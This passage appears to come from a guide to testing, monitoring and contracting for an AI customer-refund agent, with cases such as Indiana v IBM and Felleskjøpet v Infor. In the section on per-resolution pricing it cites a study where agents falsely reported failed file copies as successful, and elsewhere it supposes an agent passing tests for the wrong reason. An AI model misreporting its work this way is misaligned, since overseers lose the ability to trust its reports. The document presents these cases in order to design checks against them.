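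| 4 | Clumsy but accurate wording | Goes on a list for the next release |

A conditional pass needs a deadline and a financial incentive to meet it. The retailer might hold back 10% of the price until the supplier has cleared the grade 3 list, and treat a missed deadline as a failed test. Otherwise, the supplier's engineers are likely to move on to another customer and leave the list unfinished.

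Retests need a cap because an agent at the contract's 1% limit has a 5% chance of passing one test but about a 14% chance of passing at least one of three. The retailer should allow at most two retests, each on new cases. Each should cover the whole test, because a repair to the agent's handling of missing parcels may also change how it treats faulty kettles. After a third failure, the retailer should be able to choose between a lower price and its money back.

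A buyer that has already paid loses much of its influence over repairs. UpperEdge writes that Zimmer Biomet's contract made roughly $50 million of Deloitte's $63 million in fees due on set dates, and that the few milestone payments depended on estimates of how much of the work was done. National Grid paid Wipro about $71 million during the project and another $69 million after go-live.

The retailer could instead pay 30% during the build, 50% on acceptance and 20% after three months of full use. Suppliers reasonably object that a slow buyer can then leave them short of cash. The contract could therefore make the acceptance payment due if the retailer doesn't start the test within 30 days of receiving a version ready for testing, without treating that version as accepted.

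### A rollout that changed how drivers behaved

Even a strict test on past cases can't show how people will react to a new system. A pending lawsuit in Texas alleges a failure of this kind. In its *Plaintiff's Original Petition* (2026), Chaac Pizza Northeast, which runs about 111 Pizza Hut restaurants, seeks at least $100 million from Pizza Hut for requiring it to use Dragontail. The software connects a restaurant's kitchen, tills and outside delivery companies, and Pizza Hut advertised it as using artificial intelligence to optimize food delivery.

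Chaac relies on DoorDash drivers for delivery. It alleges that Dragontail let them see when the next orders would be ready, so they waited up to 15 minutes to collect several at once. They could also see which customers had left no tip or planned to pay cash, and were less willing to take those orders. Chaac says that more than 90% of its orders arrived within 30 minutes before Dragontail and that only about half did afterward. In its New York City market, sales went from growing 10.19% to falling 9.78%.

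Pizza Hut told Restaurant Dive that it was reviewing the claim and would respond through legal channels. Chaac's comparison of sales before and after the rollout does not rule out other causes, such as a change in DoorDash's own practices. Chaac says it only recently worked out that the software was responsible.

But the numbers are useful for setting a pass mark. Pizza Hut's minimum standard requires 40% of orders to arrive within 30 minutes. By Chaac's figures, its restaurants fell from 90% to 50%, which would still have met that standard. A buyer that tests only against a minimum can therefore accept a system much worse than the one it replaces. The retailer should also measure how well its own staff handle refunds, and require the agent to do at least as well on the failures that matter most.

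The alleged harm came from drivers who could see more than before, so replaying old orders would not have revealed it. Chaac had no right to refuse the software, because its franchise agreement left such decisions to Pizza Hut's "reasonable business judgment". The retailer's refund supervisors, who will deal with the agent's mistakes every day, should at least have a vote on whether it goes live.

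### Freezing the agent and sealing the cases

Before the test starts, the supplier should freeze everything that could affect a refund decision. That includes the dated version of the language model, the agent's instructions, the amount of reasoning it does before it answers, its connections to the order and carrier systems, and the limits in the payment software. The two companies can store the instructions and settings in a file and record its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The retailer can't hash a model that runs on somebody else's servers, so the contract should forbid the supplier to use a model name that the model's developer can switch to a newer version without notice.

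Suppliers will want to fix an obvious fault halfway through a test. They should be free to do so, but that test then ends and counts as an attempt, and a new one starts with new cases.

The retailer should keep the test cases hidden from the supplier. NIST's blind testing program will not replace the retailer's own test. PYMNTS reports that the program is starting with quantum science, genomics and video for public safety, and that NIST warns against using early results to predict performance in other applications.

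Even if the test cases are sealed, a supplier that runs the agent on its own servers can read each conversation as it happens. The retailer should therefore use each case only once and finish the whole test within a few days. It should give the supplier the hash of the case file beforehand, so that the supplier can later check that nobody changed the answers. The supplier also needs a separate practice set of about 300 conversations from the same period, because without realistic examples it will fail over problems it could have fixed in a week.

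The records should let a stranger reconstruct any conversation. For each one, the retailer needs the messages, the order and carrier data the agent received, every action it tried to take, the version in use, the grader's verdict and the name of anyone who overruled it. The log should also record the retailer's own delays, such as granting access to the order system a week late.

### Running beside the staff

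Once the agent has passed on sealed cases, it can work on live requests without being able to act on them. Employees answer customers as usual, while the agent receives the same information and records the decision it would have made. The payment system does not carry out that decision. Similarly, companies that replace a payroll system often run the old and new systems together for a month and compare every paycheck. Such a comparison would have made errors as widespread as National Grid's hard to miss.

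The retailer would handle about 23,000 conversations in two weeks. Suppose the agent and the employee reach different decisions in 5% of them, or 1,150. Two supervisors read a random 300 of these without knowing which decision was the agent's. They find that the agent was wrong in 90, the employee was wrong in 180, and the rules were unclear in 30. The agent was therefore wrong in about 1.5% of all conversations and the employees in about 3%. Both figures leave out conversations where both made the same mistake, so the supervisors should also read a sample of those where the agent and the employee agreed.

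This method can't test the agent's conversation, because the customer is answering the employee's questions. The agent might have asked for a photograph when the employee didn't. The method also can't show whether fraudsters will try harder once they know a machine is answering. The retailer can only learn those things by letting the agent talk to real customers.

### Releasing it in stages

The retailer can limit the damage by first giving the agent a small share of the traffic and agreeing in advance when to take that traffic back. The thresholds for taking it back apply to unauthorized refunds and use the acceptance test's good and poor levels, 0.2% and 1%.

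| Stage | Share of live requests | What people check | Go back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5%, for 500 conversations | Every payment, before it goes out | 4 or more unauthorized refunds |
| 2 | 10%, for two weeks | A random 1,000 conversations | 6 or more |
| 3 | 50%, for two weeks | A random 1,000 conversations | 6 or more |
| 4 | 100% | A weekly sample | The contract's continuing limits apply |

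At each stage, a good agent would trip the threshold by chance only about 2% of the time. An agent at the 1% limit would trip the first threshold 74% of the time and each of the next two 93% of the time. One exposure of another customer's data, or one payment that breaks a limit in the payment software, should stop the release at any stage.

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a working example of such rules before release. An AI assistant for marketing staff went through 38 test runs over more than 20 internal releases. After each run, the version was promoted, held for a person to review, or rolled back. A version needed, for example, to pass 95% of safety tests and to cite sources in 80% of the answers that required them. It was rolled back if any measure fell below 70% of its target. Two early versions were rolled back because they cited too few sources,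 and both would have passed without that measure.

Maiorano's thresholds are too loose for a refund agent. A version that passed only 67% of the safety tests would be held for review, not rolled back, because the rollback threshold is 66.5%. Holding a version does little harm before release because no customers are using it yet. But an agent already talking to customers keeps running while it is held, so the retailer needs a much stricter threshold for switching it off.

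Maiorano also compared the gate's automatic checks with an AI judge's verdicts on 60 cases, and the two agreed barely more than chance (a kappa of 0.13). The automatic checks caught slow replies and requests sent to the wrong part of the system, which the judge couldn't see in the text. The judge caught poor answers that the checks had passed. Both the test's grader and the people who review live conversations therefore need the logs.

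A retailer that dismisses its refund staff on the day the agent takes over has no fallback, even if the contract allows it to go back. It should keep enough trained people to handle the whole load until stage 4 has run for a few months, and count their wages as part of the price of the agent.

### When the supplier disputes the result

A supplier whose agent fails will look for something wrong with the test, and sometimes the test will be at fault. *Tata Consultancy Services Ltd v Disclosure and Barring Service*, an English case about a British agency that runs criminal record checks, involved a typical dispute. The supplier blamed a late go-live on the agency's hosting company, and the agency answered that the supplier's software wasn't ready to run on any server.

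For the refund agent, the most likely complaint is that the retailer's data was poor. This objection is good if the test data was worse than the live data, for example because someone lost the carrier's records when copying the order system, but weak if the live records have the same gaps. In that case the agent will encounter the gaps every day, and the specification already requires it to hand over when a record is missing.

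Another complaint is that the test was harder than ordinary use. The retailer can check this by having experienced employees decide a sample of the test cases without seeing the answers. If they get 4% wrong and the contract allows the agent only 1%, either the cases are unusually hard or the rules are unclear, and the two companies should find out which before they argue about the agent's error rate.

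A joint review can settle most of this in a day or two. One person from each side reads every failed conversation, and together they decide whether the agent, the data, the answer key or an unclear rule caused the failure. If they can't agree, an independent expert named in the contract decides within a week.

The review should cover passes as well as failures. A supplier has no reason to challenge cases that its agent passed by luck, so a review of failures alone can only improve the score. Suppose the agent fails nine of 915 conversations in a test that allows four failures. Three failures came from cases in which the test copy had lost the carrier's records, and two from mistakes in the answer key. If 20 cases lost those records, the reviewers should remove all 20, including the 17 that the agent passed. They should also look for wrong answers in a random sample of the other passes. If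 they find none, the retailer replaces the 22 removed cases from a sealed reserve. The agent passes if it handles all the replacements correctly, because it has then failed four of 915.

### What a passed test leaves unchecked

A system can also pass a fair test for the wrong reasons. Frochte and Schmidt (2026), in *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, studied this by treating AI agents as an engineering office hired by a client. Each agent received a description of a device and measurements of its behavior, and had to build a computer model of the device from standard parts and deliver it with a report. The researchers tested 16 language models on four simulated devices and a real switching magnet, and checked each delivery in several ways.

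One delivery was a model of a battery-powered motor. It matched every measurement almost as closely as the noise in the data allowed, as well as five experiments that no agent had seen. But in the model, the motor took in 31.4 kilojoules of electrical energy and put out 59.2 kilojoules of mechanical energy, which is impossible. A real motor of this type has a single constant that links voltage to speed and torque to current. The agent had fitted two separate numbers for it, and other errors in the model hid the difference. A simple comparison of energy in and energy out revealed the fault, which more tests of the same kind would not have found.

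The agents also delivered work that failed tests they could have run themselves. Nine of the language models matched the data on at least one simulated device, and together they had 58 failed runs. In 39 of those, the model the agent built missed the pass mark even on the data used to build it. The task had stated how noisy the measurements were but not how close a model had to come. When the researchers stated the pass mark in a follow-up on three combinations of language model and task, the agents checked their work against it and more deliveries passed. The follow-up was small, but putting the limits in the tender costs little, so the retailer has reason to do that instead of keeping them for the acceptance test.

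The refund agent could have a fault like the motor's. Suppose 97% of customers who report a missing parcel are telling the truth. An agent that paid them all without checking the carrier's record would be right 97% of the time on ordinary claims. If the test contained few false claims, the agent might pass, then steadily lose the company money once people learned that it paid every missing-parcel claim.

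The retailer can check the logs to see whether the agent used the carrier's record. In every missing-parcel case, the agent should have opened the record before it paid, and the reason it gave should match the record. The retailer can also rerun a case with one fact changed. If the record now shows a signed delivery and the agent still pays at once, it was not using the record.

An engineer could open the faulty motor model and find the two numbers. The retailer can read the refund agent's instructions and check its connections to other systems, but nobody can yet read a large language model's reasons from its internal numbers in the same way. Checking the logs and testing altered cases can reveal a wrong reason only if someone thought to look for it.

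## Keeping the system to its promise after acceptance

The acceptance test and the staged release end within a few months, but the retailer may rely on the refund agent for years. Contracts cover that period with service levels, which are performance figures the supplier must keep meeting. A supplier that misses one usually owes the buyer a credit, which is deducted from its fee. Indiana and IBM spent nine years in court arguing over the legal effect of missing such a figure and paying for it.

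### Indiana's welfare contract

In December 2006 Indiana hired IBM for ten years and $1.3 billion to modernize how the state handled applications for food stamps, Medicaid and other benefits. Applicants, who usually had to see a case worker in person, would instead apply online or by telephone, and central offices would process the applications. IBM and its subcontractors would move the state's 92 counties to the new system region by region.

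In *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation*, Chief Judge Vaidik (2014) describes a contract under which IBM owed between $150,000 and $350,000 for missing a critical transition milestone, but only $500 to $5,000 for missing a key performance indicator, such as the one for processing applications on time. The contract also had service levels for accuracy, but they would apply only once the new system ran in every county, which never happened. The two sides agreed to bring eleven of the performance indicators into force early, in September 2008.

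The project struggled from the start. In June 2007 the state official in charge complained to IBM of "tens of thousands of calls unanswered". Then a recession, severe floods and a new state health insurance program raised the number of applications. State officials still praised the project in public, and in October 2008 one of them gave IBM mostly nines and tens out of ten in a customer survey.

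A new official took over and sent IBM a list of 36 complaints in March 2009. IBM replied that 21 did not relate to any measure in the contract and six concerned standards that were not yet in force. By IBM's count, that left nine that Indiana could check against a current target. The two sides agreed on a correction plan in July, but applications were still late in September, and the state ended the contract in October. By then the system had reached 59 counties, and Indiana had paid about $437 million. On the day the state ended the contract, the governor said that IBM had tried hard and that the concept was flawed.

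### How much a missed target matters

Indiana and IBM sued each other in 2010. After a six-week trial with 92 witnesses, the trial judge ruled in 2012 that IBM had not materially breached the contract. IBM consistently met 19 of 24 performance indicators but kept missing those for timeliness. The state estimated that at least 80,000 of a million applications were late over twelve months. But the contract set the same damages for every indicator, so the judge concluded that both sides had considered them equally important. He also treated the damages IBM had paid as an alternative to meeting the targets. He weighed the failures against the benefits to the state, including less fraud and savings of about $40 million a year. The court awarded IBM a total of $62.7 million.

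The Court of Appeals reversed the ruling on breach in 2014. It held that the heart of the contract was to provide timely services to poor people within federal rules, and that IBM had failed to do this. The court relied on a list of policy objectives near the beginning of the contract. IBM objected that another clause prevented those objectives from adding to its obligations.

In *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (Justice David, 2016), the Indiana Supreme Court agreed with IBM about the objectives but still found a material breach. It held that if a contract provides its own standard for a material breach, judges must apply that standard instead of the general law's list of factors. This contract let the state terminate for a series of breaches that were material together, "considering this Agreement as a whole". IBM's failures together met that standard, although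 no single one was serious enough.

The court rejected the trial judge's other reasons too. Paying the damages did not excuse the missed targets, because the damages clause expressly preserved the state's right to end the contract. The recession and the floods did not excuse them either, because IBM had not asked for a contract change or given the required notice. The benefits the state had received and its motives for ending the contract were irrelevant. One of the contract's eight standards was the state's satisfaction, and the court asked whether a reasonable person would have been dissatisfied. IBM's executives had admitted at trial that the state had good reason to be dissatisfied, and the praise from 2008 did not show that it was satisfied in 2009.

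The case then went back to the trial court to settle the amounts. According to David (2019), in *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana*, the state's damages were $128 million. IBM was still entitled to $49.5 million for equipment the state had kept and subcontracts it had taken over. Subtracting this and a small sum for extra work left IBM owing $78.2 million. One judge dissented because most of the damages covered the cost of a different, more expensive system with more local staff, which IBM had never agreed to build.

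### Choosing what to measure

Indiana cared most about timeliness but set the same credit for it as for document indexing. The law firm Pillsbury's *Indiana vs. IBM*, written before the appeals, argues that a trivial credit can be worse than none, because the supplier may conclude that the measure doesn't matter. Pillsbury also advises buyers to set service levels before signing, when they still have bargaining power, and to include a right to leave if the supplier misses them for, say, three months in a row. Mondaq's *Service performance remedies in outsourcing agreements* adds that the credit should not be the buyer's only remedy.

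A small credit may not deter a supplier that can save more by letting performance slip. Suppose the refund agent's supplier could save 15 cents per conversation, or $7,500 a month, by using a cheaper model that makes unauthorized refunds in 3% of conversations instead of 1%. The retailer would make 1,000 more unauthorized refunds a month, which would cost it $40,000 at $40 each. A credit of $5,000, the highest that Indiana attached to an indicator, would still leave the supplier $2,500 better off. A credit of $40 for each unauthorized refund above the limit would make the switch very unprofitable. It would also be more likely to be enforceable because it is a reasonable estimate of the retailer's loss. Vaidik explains that Indiana judges enforce damages that estimate a loss but not penalties meant to force a supplier to perform.

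The retailer can measure the rate of unauthorized refunds by grading 1,500 random conversations a month. An agent at the 1% limit would average 15 in that sample, and the contract could treat more than 22 as a miss. That agent would then miss the service level in about 3% of months, while an agent at 2% would miss it in about 92%. The chance of missing three months in a row is close to zero at 1% and about 78% at 2%, so Pillsbury's rule works well here.

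Larger credits also give a supplier more reason to focus on the indicator instead of the service it is meant to measure. A welfare contractor judged only on speed could meet its target by rejecting every incomplete application. In 2009 federal regulators complained that Indiana was wrongly denying people benefits, although none of the judges traced this to a target. The best protection is to pair each indicator with another that gets worse if the supplier cheats on the first.

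| Indicator | A bad way to meet it | Indicator to pair with it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized refunds | Refuse every doubtful claim | Wrongful refusals |
| Needless handovers | Ignore customers who ask for a person | Requests for a person that the agent did not honor |
| Reply time | Give the model less time to reason | Customers who write again about the same order within 14 days |
| Customer ratings | Pay anyone who complains | Unauthorized refunds |

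After the month has ended, the retailer should also select its own sample of conversations to grade from complete logs. If the supplier picks the sample or can predict it, it can easily meet even a well-paired set of indicators.

### When the model changes

Indiana could see each county move to the new system, but the retailer may see no sign that the supplier has replaced the model behind the refund agent, or that the model's developer has changed it without telling the supplier.

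Developers usually let customers request a dated version of a model, which implies that the version will stay the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) lists reasons why it might not. A developer may change its software or hardware, retrain the model to block a newly discovered trick, or quietly switch to a compressed version that costs less to run, and outsiders rarely check for such changes.

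Customers could check for changes more often when the developer returns the probability that the model gave to each piece of text in its reply. These probabilities shift when the model changes, even after a single step of further training, and tracking them can be up to a thousand times cheaper than other methods. But only 23% of the model services that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many developers' models, returned these probabilities.

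A model can drift even if its developer believes nothing has changed. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) reports that the setup behind a fixed model name keeps drifting and rotating through many distinct states. Its example is an OpenAI model with a date in its name, which many buyers would take as a promise that the model won't change. Much of this drift may not matter to a customer asking about a kettle, but a buyer can only find out by measuring the agent's behavior.

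Deliberate substitution is harder to prove. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a provider that sends only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model and bills for all of them at the full rate. Honest providers also differ, for example in how much randomness they allow and what hidden instructions they add. Those differences tend to shift a whole batch of replies, while a substitute model produces individual replies that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. *API-TAIL* uses this distinction to detect substitution. The method found low rates of substitution with few queries in mixtures the researchers had made themselves, which shows that a buyer could catch such a provider but not how common such providers are.

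A reseller could also swap the agreed model for a cheaper one. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) compares models bought through resellers with the same models bought directly, using questions that the real model gets right and several cheaper ones get wrong. Similarly, while testing the agent, the retailer can collect 50 refund conversations that the agreed model handles well and cheaper models don't, keep them secret, and run a few every week.

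### Clauses for a changing agent

The contract should list everything that the acceptance test held fixed, and the log of each live conversation should record which version of the system handled it, because a false log entry is much easier to prove than a gradual decline in the system's performance.

The supplier should give 60 days' notice of planned changes so that the retailer has time to test them. If the model's developer announces that it is withdrawing a version, the supplier should tell the retailer within two working days. Security fixes can't wait 60 days, so the supplier should be free to make them at once, as long as it tells the retailer the same day and the test follows.

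All other changes should go through the acceptance test again, with new sealed cases, before the new version is used with customers. The supplier should pay for tests of its own changes, and the retailer for tests required by its policy changes. At about 92 hours of reading for a full test, four changes a year would take roughly 370 hours. For small changes, the parties can avoid much of that reading by running the old and new versions on the same cases and reading only the conversations where the decisions differ. This comparison can show that a new version is no worse than the old one, but not that it meets the limits, so the contract should still require a full test at least once a year.

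If the new version fails, the retailer needs a right to stay on the old one at the same price or to leave without a termination fee. Suppliers can reasonably object that keeping an old version running for each customer is expensive, so the right to stay could end after six months. That right also ends if the developer withdraws the model, so the right to leave matters more. A retailer that wants to be able to stay for years can ask for an agent built on a model with downloadable weights, which nobody can withdraw from a company that has a copy.

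These clauses depend on someone noticing the change. *AgentSLA* (Jouneaux and Cabot, 2025) proposes a machine-readable language for AI service levels. It measures drift by subtracting the previous period's average from the latest period's. This would catch a sudden fall in quality but could miss a slow one. If an agent's failure rate rises by 0.1 percentage points each month, every monthly comparison shows a change of only 0.1 points, although the rate has risen by 1.2 points after a year. The retailer should therefore compare the agent's performance with a fixed figure, such as the promised limit.

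### A running check

A monthly count takes a month to reveal a problem. The retailer can find serious problems sooner with a running number like the one that can shorten the acceptance test, but designed to raise an alarm rather than prove that the agent is good.

Suppose the supplier promises that the system will make unauthorized refunds in at most 1% of conversations, and the retailer fears that a cheaper model would make them in 3%. The retailer keeps a running number that starts at 1. A conversation with an unauthorized refund is three times as likely at 3% as at 1%, so the retailer multiplies the number by 3 after each one. A conversation without one is slightly less likely, so the retailer multiplies by 0.97 / 0.99, or about 0.98. It raises the alarm if the number reaches 20. Three failures in the first 17 conversations are enough, as are four in the first 72 or five in the first 127.

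If the agent keeps its promise, the chance that the number ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the retailer looks. If the true rate is 3%, the number takes about 260 graded conversations on average to reach 20. The standard approximation gives roughly 230, which is too low because the number usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it. A retailer that grades 50 conversations a day would detect the broken promise in about a week.

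| True rate of unauthorized refunds | Average wait for the alarm | At 50 graded conversations a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 1,700 conversations | 5 weeks |
| 3% | about 260 | 5 days |
| 5% | about 100 | 2 days |

The check is slow at a 2% failure rate and useless at 1.5%, because the number tends to shrink when the rate is below about 1.8%. The monthly count covers that range better, so the retailer should use both.

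A long good record also makes the check slower to detect a later decline. After 1,000 conversations at a failure rate of 0.2%, the number would typically be around one hundred-millionth. If the supplier then switched to the cheaper model, the check would need about 1,600 more conversations, or a month, to raise the alarm. The retailer should therefore reset the number to 1 at the start of each month and with each new version.

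Resetting gives an honest supplier more chances of a false alarm. If its agent fails exactly 1% of the time, the risk over twelve months could be as high as 46%. If the supplier objects, the parties can raise the threshold to 240, which brings the risk for the year back to at most 5% but lengthens the wait for an alarm to about 450 conversations when the agent fails 3% of the time. An agent as good as the acceptance test suggested is unlikely to reach either threshold. At a failure rate of 0.2%, the chance of reaching even 20 in a given month is below one in 10,000.

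An alarm should have consequences that both sides can accept quickly. The supplier might have two working days to explain what changed, while the retailer sends the traffic back to the previous version or to its staff. An alarm should not count as a breach by itself, because some alarms will be false.

### Paying so that the better model is worth running

Monitoring would matter less if the supplier earned more by using the better model. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) describes a supplier that can answer each request with a good, expensive model or a worse, cheap one. The buyer sees only whether each task succeeded and can leave at any time. Under these conditions, several natural payment schemes reward the supplier for using the cheap model.

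A flat fee most plainly rewards the provider for using a cheaper model, because the provider keeps whatever it saves. Paying for each success doesn't remove this incentive if the buyer needs only one success, such as the proof of a theorem, and then leaves. The provider collects a single payment whichever model it uses, so it prefers the model with the lower expected cost per success. In an example from Velasevic and colleagues that uses a set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 1.22 times as often as the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet but cost 3.36 times as much, so each success cost about 2.8 times as much.

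The retailer won't leave after one good refund, but it has a milder version of the problem. Suppose it pays $2 for each conversation the agent handles correctly, and the good model succeeds 99% of the time and the cheap one 97%. With the cheap model, the supplier earns 4 cents less per conversation but spends 15 cents less. At 50,000 conversations a month, it gains $5,500 a month by switching.

Another option is to pay a large sum only if every task succeeds. In a fixed-length contract, this rule gets the provider to use the better model for the lowest expected payment. But if the contract runs until the buyer leaves after the first failure, the record will always include a failure. The provider then never gets paid, so it has no financial reason to use the better model instead of the cheap one.

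Velasevic and colleagues look for a payment rule that works whenever the buyer leaves and keeps the maximum payment as small as possible. They prove that the best such rule pays a fixed sum if the final record is at least as likely to have come from the good model as from the cheap one, and nothing otherwise. With failure rates of 1% and 3%, the retailer pays if its running number is 1 or less. After 1,000 conversations, the supplier would be paid if it had at most 18 failures. The good model would average 10 and the cheap one 30.

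The size of the payment comes from a fraction:

payment = expected saving from using the cheap model / difference between the two models' records

The difference is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models assign to any event. It runs from 0, when their records look the same, to 1, when the records never overlap. The payment is the saving from cheating divided by this distance, calculated for whichever way of cheating makes the result largest. If cheating saves $20,000, the payment is $25,000 at a distance of 0.8 and $200,000 at a distance of 0.1. A buyer that measures quality poorly has to pay much more for the same good behavior.

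The strict version is harsh on honest suppliers. Even if an agent fails only 1% of the time, the number has a slightly better than even chance of rising above 1 at some point, and a cynical buyer could wait for that moment and leave without paying. Raising the cutoff from 1 to 20 limits this risk to 5%, but the payment then has to be larger.

The buyer also needs to know how often the cheap model fails, and it usually doesn't. Velasevic and colleagues offer a version of the check that needs only the promised success rate. Before each conversation, the buyer in effect bets against the promise, and its running total grows when the agent does worse than promised. If the promised success rate is 99%, a stake of about 2.02 multiplies the total by 3 after a failure and by 0.98 after a success, as in the retailer's check. A different stake makes the check less efficient against that particular model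 but protects an honest supplier equally well.

The theory assumes that the buyer can dictate the terms and will leave at the worst moment for the supplier, which is rarely true of a retailer with one supplier and a busy season ahead. Suppliers would also be reluctant to accept a single payment at the end, though the rule can be adapted to monthly payments with refunds. The retailer could pay 80% of the fee as usual each month and release the other 20% if the running number has stayed below 20. This arrangement loses the theorem's guarantee, but it gives the supplier a reason to keep the better model.

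### Paying per resolved case

Suppliers have begun to offer payment by result. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reports that OpenAI lets some major customers pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a support conversation. Rike and Buchanan's *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (2026) reports that 23% of surveyed companies that build AI products used such pricing, up from 18% six months earlier.

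Outcome-based pricing appeals to buyers because they no longer pay for failed conversations. But the price depends on what counts as "resolved", and Velasco (2026), in *Pricing por resultado en IA*, notes that Zendesk, Salesforce and HubSpot each define the result they bill for differently. According to AIFind's *Zendesk Outcome AI* (2026), Zendesk checks the quality and completeness of each outcome itself, so it also decides what to bill for. Tutova (2026), in *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90%*, describes this pricing as a bet by Zendesk's chief executive.

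Salesforce charges $2 for each resolution and nothing if the customer asks for a person or gives up, according to TIC's en la Web's *Salesforce cobra 2 dólares por ticket resuelto* (2026). The article describes a gray area when a generic answer closes the chat without solving the customer's problem.

For a refund agent, the definition also rewards the wrong behavior. The easiest way to satisfy a customer is to pay, so an agent that approves a false claim resolves the conversation at once, and the supplier earns $2 while the retailer loses $40. As with any payment per finished conversation, the supplier also has a reason to avoid handing customers over to a person. In California, avoiding handovers could now cause the retailer to break the law. From January 1, businesses there must try to connect customers stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call them back, according to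 PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

A supplier that loses money on every case has a strong reason to cut its costs, and the buyer can't easily tell whether the savings came from better engineering or a worse model. Rike and Buchanan report that Intercom priced its support agent at $0.99 per resolution when it expected each one to cost $1.21. Intercom's margins later improved greatly.

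An agent's report that it has finished a task is poor evidence for billing the customer. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, asked agents built on seven models to copy a file to another site and confirm that it had arrived. The researchers counted a copy as successful only if the file arrived within 30 seconds, a deadline they had not given the agents. In 56 trials with no deliberately introduced fault, the copy missed the deadline 23 times, and in 19 of those cases the file had still not arrived when the researchers stopped watching. The agents reported success in 21 of the 23. An AI judge that read only the conversation approved none of the 23 failures, but it approved only 13 of the 33 successes.

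Orzechowski and colleagues then had a separate program check the storage system directly and refuse to accept a task as complete until the file was there. In 112 further trials, half of them with a deliberate delay, the program accepted 109 tasks, and later checks contradicted none of them. For the two models whose charges they recorded, the check raised the cost by 5% to 17%, partly because it made agents try again. The study covers two simple tasks on one storage service, and it is harder to check whether a refund was deserved than whether a file has arrived.

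The retailer can use its own records for much of the definition of a resolved conversation. A conversation could count as resolved if the payment system shows the amount that the refund policy requires, or if the agent refused correctly and named the rule. It would not count if the customer had to write again within 14 days because of something the agent got wrong or left out. The supplier should keep its fee if the customer writes again only to dispute a correct refusal. The retailer should pay the same $2 for a correct handover and nothing for a needless one, so that the supplier gains nothing by keeping conversations the agent should hand over. The credit of $40 for each unauthorized refund above the limit should continue to apply, because losing a $2 fee would not deter the supplier.

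Neither side will want to dispute 50,000 conversations one by one, so they can adjust the bill using the sample that the retailer already grades. Suppose the supplier bills $90,000 for 45,000 conversations in a month. Of the 1,500 conversations the retailer graded, the supplier billed for 1,350, and 108 of those, or 8%, do not meet the definition. The retailer deducts 8% of the bill, or $7,200. The true figure could be about $1,300 higher or lower, but if the sample is random, these errors largely cancel out over a year.

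## Ending the contract and recovering losses

If the monthly samples keep showing that the refund agent isn't performing as promised, the retailer can go on collecting credits or end the contract and claim its losses from the failure. Ending the contract is riskier, because a party that does so without good grounds is itself in breach. Buyers and suppliers have both made this mistake, sometimes on projects that were going very badly.

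### A buyer that left too early

In April 2014 the Norwegian agricultural cooperative Felleskjøpet hired the software maker Infor to replace its in-house business software with an ERP system. The milestone for building and installing the finance and trade parts slipped from the spring of 2015 to June 30, and Felleskjøpet rejected that delivery too. In November Infor paused the work to replan it. Felleskjøpet ended the contract in February 2016, and in 2018 a district court awarded the cooperative NOK 288 million, finding Infor at least grossly negligent. In July 2021 an appeal court instead ordered Felleskjøpet to pay Infor NOK 84 million.

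The two courts disagreed mainly about some emails from July 2015. Manshaus, Otterlei and Brodersen explain in *Termination of ERP contract* that the appeal court read the emails as an agreement to drop the June 30 deadline and set a new one. The parties never set one, so Infor could not be late. Even if the June 30 deadline had still applied, Felleskjøpet had lost its right to terminate for delay by letting Infor continue after the period for daily delay damages ended in October.

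The pause did not justify ending the contract either. The appeal court found that Infor had spent about 7,000 hours on re-planning during the pause and had not used it to force a higher price on the customer, whereas Atos had tried to do that to De Beers.

Felleskjøpet's letters were also defective. In December it warned Infor that the contract would end automatically unless Infor met certain conditions, but the contract required the customer to reassess after the deadline and then decide whether to terminate. On New Year's Eve Felleskjøpet proposed a two-week working period without repeating its demand that Infor restart the project, so the court treated that demand as dropped.

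Langemark translates the appeal judges' reasoning in *Important ruling on the "nuclear bomb" of IT contracts*. They set a stricter threshold for ending this contract because the system was large and tailored to one customer, delays are common in such projects, and Infor had put in a lot of work. He also notes that the case file grew from 3,600 pages in the first court to 13,000 on appeal. Arbitration would normally have ended with the first decision.

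Norway's Supreme Court refused to hear Felleskjøpet's appeal in December 2021, which left the ruling on damages in place. A day later it set aside the award of about NOK 50 million in legal costs because Infor had not shown that it would have to bear the value-added tax included in that amount, according to the Supreme Court of Norway's *HR-2021-2563-U* (2021).

The case depended on Norwegian law and a Norwegian government template, but a retailer could easily repeat the mistake. If the agent fails its acceptance test and the two sides agree by email to "find a new date", the retailer should add that the old date stays in force until both sides sign a new one.

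### A supplier that left over an invoice

IBM's project for the Co-op's insurer was in worse shape than Felleskjøpet's. The motor insurance system was due in August 2016, but in April 2017 IBM forecast that the system's two parts would arrive in September 2018 and March 2019. According to Linklaters, testers recorded 1,784 defects between October 2016 and the end of the contract, 548 of them in the two most severe classes. But the contract ended over an unpaid £2.9 million invoice.

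In *CIS General Insurance Ltd v IBM United Kingdom Ltd* (2021), the England and Wales High Court found that the money invoiced for software licenses was due. IBM's managers had discussed whether to send the invoice, and one wrote that it "could be one of our few levers" in the dispute. The insurer rejected the invoice three days later because it lacked a purchase order number, which the insurer had wrongly refused to supply.

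IBM could end the contract only over invoices that its customer, an insurer, had not disputed. The judge decided that the insurer had genuinely believed it did not owe the money, so its short email counted as a dispute even though its reason was wrong. IBM's termination in July 2017 was therefore a repudiatory breach. If the insurer had missed the seven-business-day deadline for disputing the invoice, IBM could lawfully have ended the contract, however late IBM's own work was.

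The judge thought that by then both sides had given up on the project and were looking for the cheapest way out. She did not find that IBM had acted in "wilful default", because it had sincerely misread its rights.

Withholding the agent's monthly fee is the obvious way for the retailer to put pressure on the supplier, and the contract probably has a similar deadline. The retailer should pay what it doesn't dispute and state in writing, before the deadline, how much it is withholding and why.

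### Getting the money back

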